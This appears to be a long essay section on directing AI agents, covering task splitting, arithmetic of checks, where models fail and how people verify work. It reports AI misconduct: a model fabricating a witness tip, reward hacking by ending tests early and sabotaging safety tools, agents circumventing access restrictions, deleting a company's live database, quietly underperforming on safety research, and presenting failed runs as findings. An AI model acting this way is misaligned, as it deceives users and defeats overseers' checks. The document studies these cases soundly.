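Even if agents became better than people at checking, people might keep the final responsibility. STOC requires all listed authors to be human and holds them responsible for the paper, although they may use AI to write it. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-written text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, say that human authors remain fully responsible and that AI systems still can't be authors.

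This secures a role for people, but the role may not need expertise. A director can sign accounts without understanding them, and a firm can insure itself against an agent's mistakes. Responsibility creates demand for good checkers only if good checking reduces losses. Someone also has to set the goal of reconciling the ledgers, but almost anyone can do that. The scarce skill has been turning that goal into precise rules, and agents could take over more of this by asking good questions. Directing AI could therefore stop being expertise in the economic sense while people remain in charge.

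### Signs that the skill is losing value

Researchers could test this view directly by giving the same realistic jobs to an agent working alone, an agent with an AI reviewer, an agent directed by a novice, and an agent directed by someone experienced at directing and checking. Specialists would grade the results without knowing which setup produced them, then grade them again some months later, after hidden errors had had time to appear. If the experienced person's lead over the novice shrank with each new model, the skill would be losing value. If the agent with an AI reviewer did as well as the experienced person at lower cost, employers would have little reason to pay for the skill.

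Companies could look for earlier signs in their own records. OpenAI could repeat the same set of tasks every few months and report how many successes still needed human help. Using the same tasks would remove the effect of researchers changing what they delegate. Firms could also record each time a person overrules an agent and later check who was right. As in chess, the warning sign would be that people's corrections start to make the work worse more often than better.

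Insurance prices could provide evidence from outside the companies that sell or use the agents. An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes has a financial reason to find out whether human review prevents them. If the insurer let a firm drop its reviewers without charging a higher premium, it would be risking its own money on the judgment that the reviewers made no difference.

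## How a job is split into tasks for an AI

An AI agent may be able to do every part of a long job and still fail at the whole, because one early mistake can spoil all the work that depends on it. People have long dealt with this problem by dividing work into parts small enough to check, as Gaspard de Prony did for French mathematical tables in the 1790s. People who direct AI agents can do the same. Splitting a job is probably the easiest part of directing to teach as a method, but agents have also begun to do it themselves.

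### From specification to parts

Splitting a job into tasks starts with the specification. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent jobs, counts something as a task only if its completion can be checked. "Sort out the ledgers" doesn't yet meet that standard, but "pair every invoice that appears in both ledgers and list the rest" does, because an accountant can count the entries missing from both the pairs and the list.

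The next step is to cut the job wherever it produces a result that the accountant can test. The ledger job has four such places:

| Part | What the agent needs to know | Test, written before the work starts |
|---|---|---|
| Read both ledgers into one format | Column meanings, currencies, date formats | Row counts and totals agree with the ledgers |
| Match the entries | The one-dollar tolerance; some payments settle several invoices | Last month's ledgers give the same pairs as the reconciliation done by hand |
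| Explain the leftovers | The subsidiary enters invoices a day late | A planted invoice dated 31 March in one ledger and 1 April in the other comes out as a timing difference |
| Draft the report | Which differences the auditor asks about | Every entry appears exactly once, and leftovers and rounding explain the whole gap between the balances |

Parts of a job that depend on each other should go to the same agent. If one agent matches payments to single invoices and another matches payments that settle several, both might claim the same invoice, and each would still pass its own test. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in programming. One agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text. Nine tests failed when the main agent first combined the work. If the accountant has to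 separate two such parts, both agents need the same written description of what passes between the parts.

Each part also needs its own context, meaning the overall goal, the results so far and any facts that aren't in the files. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a system that divides everyday requests into ordered subtasks, keeps the original request as the goal of every subtask. Later subtasks receive the earlier results but not the full record of how the agent reached them, which keeps dead ends out of their context.

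The accountant should split the work into tasks but give the agent all the matching rules at the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models scored 90% on average when they received a complete instruction at the start, and 65% when a simulated user revealed the same instruction piece by piece. Performance fell even with only two messages, and models that made a mistake tended not to recover. Newer models may cope better, but providing all the rules at the start takes almost no extra effort.

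Writing the tests in advance makes it harder to accept a result just because it looks finished. It also lets the accountant check early, when most damage seems to happen. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, which would be during the fourth step of a twenty-step job, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but agents rarely acted on it. The sample includes only failures, mostly on benchmark questions, so it can help people decide where to look for faults but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

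Some actions need a person's approval even if every test passes, because they can't be undone. An agent can redo a ledger match it got wrong, but it can't unsend an email to a subsidiary. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use a coding agent. In one session, the agent ran unrequested tests, which deleted the log the developer was reading. In another, its commands damaged the software setup so badly that the developer abandoned the job.

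Restarting a failed part can also repeat actions that already took effect, including payments. Ordinary software can recognise a repeated request by its identifying key, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request afresh each time, so the key may not match. The safest arrangement for the ledger job is to have the agent draft adjustments and payments, and the accountant approve each one after the report has passed its test.

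### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose a job has twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If every step must be right and mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole job comes out right is 0.97²⁰, or 54%.

The job can also be split into four blocks of five steps, with a check after each block. In this example, the check catches 80% of bad blocks and never rejects a good one, and the agent redoes each rejected block until the check accepts it. Each attempt at a block has a 0.97⁵, or 85.9%, chance of being right. The check accepts all the right attempts and a fifth of the 14.1% that are wrong, which adds 2.8%, so it accepts 88.7% of attempts. Of the accepted blocks, 85.9/88.7, or 96.8%, are right. The chance that all four are right is 0.968⁴, or about 88%.

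This improvement has a cost. Each block takes 1/0.887, or 1.13, attempts on average, so the agent performs about 22.5 steps instead of 20, and someone has to make about 4.5 checks. If a check costs as much as a step, the total is about 27. The same calculation for other numbers of blocks gives these results:

| Number of blocks | Jobs that come out right | Cost, in steps | Jobs that come out right if 1% of handovers fail |
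|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 33 | 85.6% |
| 2 | 87.1% | 28 | 86.3% |
| 4 | 87.9% | 27 | 85.2% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 31 | 80.6% |
| 20 | 88.4% | 41 | 73.0% |

The first row shows that a single check at the end, with the whole job redone whenever the check fails, raises success from 54% to 86%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from checking and redoing the work. Splitting the job mainly saves effort, because a failed check sends the agent back five steps instead of twenty.

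The table is calculated as if a check of the whole job were as good as a check of one block, but it is often worse. An accountant can compare row counts in a minute, while a misread row may be very hard to spot in the final report. If the final check caught only half of the bad jobs, the success rate would fall to 70%. Splitting helps most when it makes mistakes easier to see, so the job should be divided at points where the results can be tested, not just into equal pieces.

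Splitting a job more finely soon stops being worthwhile. Going from four blocks to twenty raises reliability by half a percentage point but increases the work by half. Fewer blocks are better when checks take more work. If each check took as much work as five steps, two blocks would require the least work, equivalent to 38 steps, compared with 45 for four blocks.

The last column shows the results if one handover in a hundred loses something, such as the rule about rounding, and no check catches it. The basic calculation ignores this problem. Twenty blocks need nineteen handovers, and the job then comes out right less often than if the agent had done it in one piece.

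Improving the check would help much more than adding blocks. With four blocks and a check that catches 95% of bad blocks, about 97% of jobs would come out right. The 80% catch rate in this example is an assumption, and people may catch far fewer errors.

### When mistakes repeat

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues argue in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that work should be split as finely as possible. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With twenty disks, it takes more than a million moves. A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, made one move at a time and saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

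In their formula, if the model gets a step right with probability p, the answer chosen by voting is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where k is the required lead. With p at 97% and a lead of three, this is 99.997%. The twenty-step job would then succeed 99.9% of the time and take about 64 single-step attempts. Splitting the job this finely makes sense because voting is automatic and every answer is short enough to compare exactly. It would be hard to use such a vote to decide whether to write off a customer's debt.

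Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces change places. Models almost never failed on most moves, but they got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the wrong answer. Splitting the puzzle into single moves failed with more than eleven pieces a side. The same model, o4-mini, got to thirteen when it was allowed to work out several moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. A model given one move at a time can't check whether that move leads to a dead end, so some steps are easier to get right together.

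Repeated mistakes would also undermine the 88% figure. Suppose one block contains a step that the agent always gets wrong. The check rejects the block four times out of five, but the agent redoes it the same way, and after five attempts on average the check passes the faulty block, so the job always comes out wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to the point just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. If a block fails twice for the same reason, the accountant should change the instructions or try a different model. Trying a different model has some support from Pushkin and Abbé, who found that different models struggled with largely different moves.

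Clustered mistakes can also make an unsplit job safer than calculated. An agent might do 97 jobs in 100 perfectly and get every step wrong in the other three. Each step would still be right 97% of the time on average, but the agent would complete 97% of jobs instead of 54%. Chen and colleagues conclude that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law, because real runs often either go well or derail badly. With such an agent, the accountant would need one early check for derailment, and splitting the job further would add little.

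### Whether splitting helps in real work

In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic compared a million conversations in Claude's chat app with a million requests to its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Claude judged whether each one succeeded and estimated how long the task would take a person working alone. The success rate for API requests fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, passing 50% at 3.5 hours. In the chat app, the rate fell much more slowly and would reach 50% at about 19 hours if the trend continued.

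Anthropic suggests that conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets people correct mistakes along the way. This is plausible, but API and chat users also choose different tasks for Claude. Companies use the API for work that suits automation, while chat users may bring tasks that benefit from discussion and avoid those they expect Claude to fail at. Experience probably affects the choice too, since Anthropic found in its March report that more experienced users attempt higher-value tasks.

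The API records are also a poor unit of comparison, because each contains a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. A company's software may already have split the job, so a reply that Claude counted as a failure could be one step of a job that later succeeded. The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation as well. The gap is therefore weak evidence that splitting a job helps, and it can't separate the benefit of smaller steps from that of a person's corrections.

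The result seems to conflict with *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, where models performed worse when an instruction was spread over several messages. That was probably because the simulated users held back requirements the model needed from the start. People in the chat app can state the whole problem first and use later messages to respond to the model's output.

Kumar and colleagues studied developers using an AI agent to work on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in software they already knew. Developers who gave the agent the whole issue at once succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 83% for those who split it into steps and handed them over one by one. Splitting took more prompts, an average of 11 per issue instead of 7.

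The difference is large, but the developers chose their own approach, and those who split the work also shared more of their expert knowledge. They included it in 64% of their requests for code changes, compared with 47% for the others. Work on an issue succeeded more than twice as often when the developer supplied such knowledge at least once. The benefit could therefore come from splitting itself, from knowledge of the software, or from the extra chances that splitting gives developers to use that knowledge. The agent also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a current agent would probably complete many more of the issues in one go.

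### Leading agents and leading people

Managers already divide up work and explain it to other people, so directing AI agents may not be an entirely new skill. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested whether people who lead AI agents well also lead people well. Each of 249 participants led six groups of three people and six groups of three GPT-4o agents. The groups solved puzzles such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Every member held some clues that nobody else had, and followers could talk only to the leader. The leader had to collect the clues and estimate how likely each of five answers was.

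Leaders' scores with people and with AI correlated at 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. The correlation was still 0.69 when the researchers controlled for typing speed, reasoning ability and skill at solving similar puzzles alone. Good leaders of both kinds of group asked more questions and had more back-and-forth, but didn't write noticeably more words. A positive tone was clearly linked to success with people, but only weakly to success with AI.

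The puzzles needed no outside knowledge, so knowledge of a subject can't explain these differences. This supports Riedl and Weidmann's view that working with AI draws on a general ability, but it also suggests that much of that ability predates AI. A company looking for someone to direct agents might do well to consider its good managers first.

The experiment doesn't show that those managers would split a job well, because nobody in it had to divide up work, write a specification or test a finished product. It also used AI followers as stand-ins for people and gave them similar instructions, which probably made the two tests more alike than managing a team and running a coding agent would be. The leaders had to draw out information that their followers held, whereas in the ledger job much of the missing information is in the accountant's head, and the hard part is realising that the agent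 needs it.

### When agents do the splitting

Many coding agents can now divide a job themselves and hand the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. Li and colleagues gave 354 programming tasks to the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, with and without the option of creating sub-agents. Claude Code completed six of the 28 longest tasks with sub-agents and two without them. But on short bug fixes, its success rate fell from 83% without sub-agents to 59% with them. With sub-agents, the models processed 1.4 to 3.3 times as much text, depending on the agent, and most jobs took longer.

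Agents still do some parts of splitting a job badly, as the failures in these runs show. Over a quarter of the 804 coordination failures that Li and colleagues identified involved agents writing over one another's files. About a fifth came from poorly balanced work, usually too many sub-agents for the time available, and another fifth from bad timing. One main agent waited for all twenty of its sub-agents to finish and ran out of time before it could combine their work. Incomplete instructions accounted for only 3% of the failures, and leaving part of the job unassigned for another 2%. In one case of unassigned work, Kimi Code gave five sub-agents different pieces of a software package but gave none of them the core module, so the result passed none of its tests.

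Dividing the job into sensible pieces was therefore rarely the main problem. Better software could prevent many of the other failures, for example by giving each sub-agent its own copy of the files. Skill at dividing jobs may lose value quickly, at least in programming.

However, these tasks came with a fixed goal and official tests, so the agents never had to find out what a particular company wanted. An agent could divide the ledger job sensibly from the files alone and still lack facts that only the accountant knows. Li and colleagues also didn't compare the agents' task splits with a person's. If a person's split added nothing once the agent had a good specification and good tests, the remaining human skill would be writing the specification and tests and deciding which actions need approval.

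People can also write general rules for how agents should delegate. *Delegent* (2026) gives an example for Claude Code. The main agent should hand investigation and testing to cheaper sub-agents, make the code changes itself, and ask for reports of at most 150 words. It should also check any fact in a report before basing a fix on it. A good manager might give a new team leader much of this advice. But anyone can copy these rules, as with the rule about 31 March, so general knowledge of how to split work is unlikely to stay scarce. The accountant's tests are harder to copy because they depend on how one company keeps its books.

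## Whether people can learn where an AI fails

To test the ledger script well, the accountant has to anticipate what the agent might get wrong. A planted invoice dated 31 March is useful only because the accountant already suspects that timing differences will cause trouble. Some failures recur so often that researchers have named them, and anyone can learn the list. Predicting which job will trigger one is harder, and what people learn about one model may not hold for the next.

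### How agents go wrong

Language models sometimes invent facts when a task calls for information they don't have. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a tip, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Claude had seen nobody and made up a witness's account to fill in the form. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The ledger agent could similarly invent a plausible reason for an unmatched entry when nothing in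 the files explains it.

Work that an agent leaves out without saying so is harder to detect, because everything that remains may be right. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of agents on 50 realistic tax assignments, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. Homeowners who have lived in a property for two of the five years before a sale can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. One agent correctly told Anna that both dates met this requirement, but didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. That omission could be expensive if the sale fell through and took another year. Someone checking the advice line by line would find no mistake, but a tax adviser would notice the missing deadline because advisers know what clients forget to ask.

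Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. Anthropic demonstrated this in a November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which IBTimes UK covered in *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. One trick the model learned was to end the program early with the signal for success, so the tests never ran. The model also began to sabotage safety tools without being trained to. The researchers had given it documents describing such tricks, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary models discover them. In the ledger job, a script could pass the comparison with last month's reconciliation by storing last month's answers. The accountant can guard against this by withholding one month's ledgers from the agent and using them for the final test.

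During a long job, an agent may drift from its goal or its limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It classes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. In these cases Claude ignored its limits while still pursuing its goal. Anthropic has also published case studies in which agents pursued goals of their own,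 such as protecting another model, against the user's instructions.

Persistence is hard to train away completely because it also makes agents useful. People want an agent to try another route when a command fails, and they don't always say which routes are off limits.

The best-known case of damage happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reconstructs it with the founder, Jeremy Crane. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. Its login details didn't match, and it chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed it to delete anything PocketOS kept with its hosting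 company, and the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments. The agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

Crane is an experienced developer and had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours, although PocketOS has since recovered the data. Several small faults had to coincide for the deletion to happen, including an overly powerful token, a shared name and no request for confirmation. Crane could have known that agents sometimes take destructive shortcuts without foreseeing this one.

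Some AI failures would surprise almost anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research tasks without any indication in its output, a problem few users would think to check for.

### The jagged frontier

The idea that AI has an uneven boundary of ability became widely known through a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues describe giving 758 consultants realistic business tasks. Some worked without AI, some could use GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and brief training in prompting it.

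One group of consultants had to invent a new kind of shoe and plan how to sell it, in 18 steps. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the steps, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. Other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using sales figures and interview notes. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, because the figures were misleading unless the reader noticed certain details in the interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training.

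Neither task looks clearly harder for a computer, and people might even have expected GPT-4 to be better with a spreadsheet than at inventing shoes. The training didn't protect the consultants from GPT-4's mistakes, perhaps because it taught them how to get more out of GPT-4 but not when to doubt it. But the researchers chose the brand task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so we can't tell from the result how often consultants meet such tasks in ordinary work.

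Models have improved a lot since then, but their abilities are still uneven. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who helped run the experiment, called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" in November 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The research group Epoch AI tested where AI models fail at the work its staff do. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement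 or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

GPT-6 Astra made a more dangerous mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report would have looked complete to anyone who didn't ask why so many answers were missing.

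Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's assessment of its own work.

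These are the habits of a hasty junior researcher, and a manager could learn to watch for them. Comparing models is harder. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Their predecessors also had different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 164, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Knowing where one model fails is therefore only a rough guide to where another will. Epoch's exercise is also small, and its staff graded work of a kind they do themselves, so another employer might find that the models fail in different places.

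### Guessing from one answer to the next

Nobody can test an AI system on everything, so people extrapolate from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied this using about 19,000 judgements across 79 subject areas. Participants saw a question and whether a person or an AI model had answered it correctly, then judged whether the same person or model would get another question right.

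The participants' guesses followed patterns consistent enough for a computer to learn to predict them. These patterns worked better for judging people than for judging AI. Someone who can solve a hard algebra problem can nearly always add fractions, because people learn fractions first. A language model's abilities may not follow this order, in which case a right answer to the algebra problem is weaker evidence that it can add fractions.

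Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models could do worse than simpler ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes were costly. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an accountant has 100 simple questions and 100 hard ones:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions it would get right | 98 | 90 |
| Hard questions it would get right | 30 | 85 |
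| Result when the accountant tries one hard question | Wrong | Right |
| What the accountant then uses it for | Simple questions only | Everything |
| Right and wrong answers received | 98 right, 2 wrong | 175 right, 25 wrong |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the stronger model is more useful. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the weaker model scores higher, with 78 against the stronger model's −75. The accountant wrongly assumed that a model that can handle hard questions can be trusted with simple ones.

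The participants judged models from written questions, without first working with them. Months of practice might correct their intuitions. Riedl and Weidmann found evidence that some people are better than others at working out what a chatbot knows. This suggests that such improvement is possible, but it doesn't show that people can predict which jobs an agent will fail.

### Developers who thought they were faster

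In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR tested whether experienced developers could predict how AI would affect their speed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

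With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. Outside experts who received a detailed description of the study were even further off. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the average predictions and results work out as follows:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
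| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The margin of error for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it could have been very small, but even then the developers were badly wrong about how much the AI helped. They were free not to use the AI on tasks where it was allowed, so if they had known which tasks it would slow down, they could have done those without it and lost almost no time.

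Years of programming and, typically, tens to hundreds of hours with AI hadn't taught the developers how it affected their speed, probably because a developer ordinarily does each task once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long the other way would have taken. Waiting for an AI to write code may also feel like less work than writing it. However, the trial measured beliefs about time, and a developer could misjudge the time and still know very well what kind of bug the AI tends to introduce.

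These results no longer describe current tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but considers the new data an unreliable measure of how much.

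The main reason is that many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Some developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

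Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves four of the twenty hours, or 20%. If the developer leaves three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the experiment covers fourteen hours of work and AI saves only one, or 7%. METR therefore believes its estimates are probably too low.

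This reasoning depends on the developers being right about which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. Their judgment may well have improved since then. But coding agents also became much better during 2025, so a developer who expected a large benefit was more likely to be right by the end of the year, even without understanding the tool any better.

### What experience can teach

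People learn about frequent, visible failures quickly. If an agent gets one job in twenty wrong and an accountant notices every error, the accountant has a 95% chance of seeing at least one in the first 60 jobs, which is six working days at ten jobs a day. But if an agent does something destructive in one job in 10,000, the same accountant has only a 22% chance of seeing it in a year of 2,500 jobs, so most users would become more confident in the agent over that year.

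Rates this low are realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety testing of its model Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Claude circumventing restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. Because millions of people use agents, even that rate produces many incidents. People have to learn about such failures from cases like PocketOS, the way pilots study other pilots' accidents.

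People learn even less from experience about failures that nobody discovers. If Anna's sale goes through in January 2027, neither she nor the person who passed on the agent's advice will ever learn that a deadline was missing, and both will remember the job as a success. An expert who reviews a sample of finished work could tell them, but they would then be learning from the expert's knowledge of tax, not from practice with the agent.

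### What goes out of date

Knowledge of what a particular model can't do soon goes out of date. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects. The best agent at the time did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, almost double that of Opus 4.8. A client who concluded in 2025 that agents couldn't do such projects would now be wrong about roughly one in six.

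Models can go from failing to succeeding at an individual task even faster. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The best average score in Epoch's tests then rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, though GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had. A new version may make a user's knowledge of where AI fails obsolete or leave most of it intact, and the user can't tell which from the version's name.

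Rules of thumb also go out of date. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) recalls choosing between Anthropic's models by difficulty, with Haiku for quick jobs, Sonnet for most work and Opus for hard problems. By September 2026, a model more powerful than Opus was available and the rule no longer worked. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps in its instructions from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. If so, an accountant who learned on older models to spell out every detail could now leave some out. But if the accountant left out the one-dollar tolerance, the agent might treat it as a routine gap and fill it in without asking.

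Professional evaluators also have trouble keeping up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they test at METR are becoming harder to measure. An accountant who uses agents between other duties can hardly expect to keep better track of where those agents fail.

The kinds of failure change more slowly than the tasks that trigger them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes a test in which part of the model's response was already written. Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, behaved destructively 40% to 48% of the time, and the newer Mythos Preview did so 18% to 25% of the time. The test was artificial, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But the newer model still had the same fault, if less often, so a user who knew about it would still have been right to guard against it.

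Some precautions also work without any knowledge of the model. Crane's safety rules could protect PocketOS only if the agent followed them, whereas a token without permission to delete live data would have stopped any agent. Keeping the original ledgers out of the AI's reach protects the accountant in the same way. These are ordinary computer security measures, and a firm can write them into its procedures once for everybody.

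For the rest, the accountant can check again where the AI fails each time the model changes. She can keep a set of finished jobs with known answers, including those that earlier models got wrong, and run them on the new model before trusting it. Twenty jobs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, so the set can reveal common problems but not rare ones. Any user could learn this habit, and it would be as useful in law as in accounting. But only someone who knows the work can choose the jobs and recognize that an answer like the one Anna received is incomplete.

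## Whether people check well enough to know what to trust

An accountant who knows that AI agents mishandle the last day of the month still has to check the ledgers. Many people don't check an AI's work, even when it would take only a few minutes. Some are careless, and others have decided, reasonably from their own point of view, that checking isn't worth their time.

### Ways to check an answer

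People can check an AI's work in several ways, and each has a characteristic gap:

| Way of checking | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the work | Most mistakes, if the second attempt is sound | Mistakes in both attempts, such as a misread instruction | About as much as doing the job by hand |
| Sample it | Frequent mistakes | Rare mistakes | Depends on the size of the sample, hardly at all on the size of the job |
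| Test it | Mistakes the tester thought of | Mistakes nobody thought of | High at first, then very little for each repeat |
| Trace its sources | Invented or misreported facts | Facts that the AI left out | Often minutes per source, if the checker has access |
| Compare independent answers | Mistakes that only one system makes | Mistakes that the systems share | Cheap to run, but someone must settle the disagreements |
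| Question the result | Odd results and hidden assumptions | Plausible mistakes | Slow, and needs some knowledge of the subject |

Redoing the whole job uses up the time saved by delegating it, so it makes sense mainly for small, important parts. Checking a sample takes less time, but the errors it can catch depend on where the sample is drawn from. If the accountant picks entries from the agent's report and looks them up in the ledgers, they can find entries the agent invented but not invoices it left out. To catch omissions, they have to pick invoices from the ledgers and look for them in the report.

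Tracing sources works best when the agent has to name them. If it must cite an invoice or a bank statement for every explanation of an unmatched entry, the accountant can quickly see that an invented explanation has no document behind it. Comparing answers from different systems has the same weakness as AI review, since systems that share a blind spot can agree on a wrong answer.

Mistakes take time to correct as well as to find. In a survey by the company Connext Global, covered by HR Dive, nearly half of respondents said that correcting AI output takes about as long as doing the task manually, and 11% said it takes longer. These are respondents' impressions from a company's own survey, and they concern only output that needed correcting.

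### When checking is worth a worker's time

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a job to an AI and how thoroughly to check the result. The worker makes these decisions in their own interest. The employer has more at stake in the job but doesn't control the decisions.

In their main example, the worker gets a job right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, and failure costs them 6 and 12. The AI's labour is free. Doing the job by hand costs the worker 5 × (1 − efficiency), and the employer bears 30% of whatever effort the worker spends. For a worker with an efficiency of 0.5, the job costs 2.5 by hand, so the payoffs are:

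- By hand, the worker gets 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0, and the employer gets 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75.
- With unchecked AI, the worker gets 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, and the employer gets 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9.

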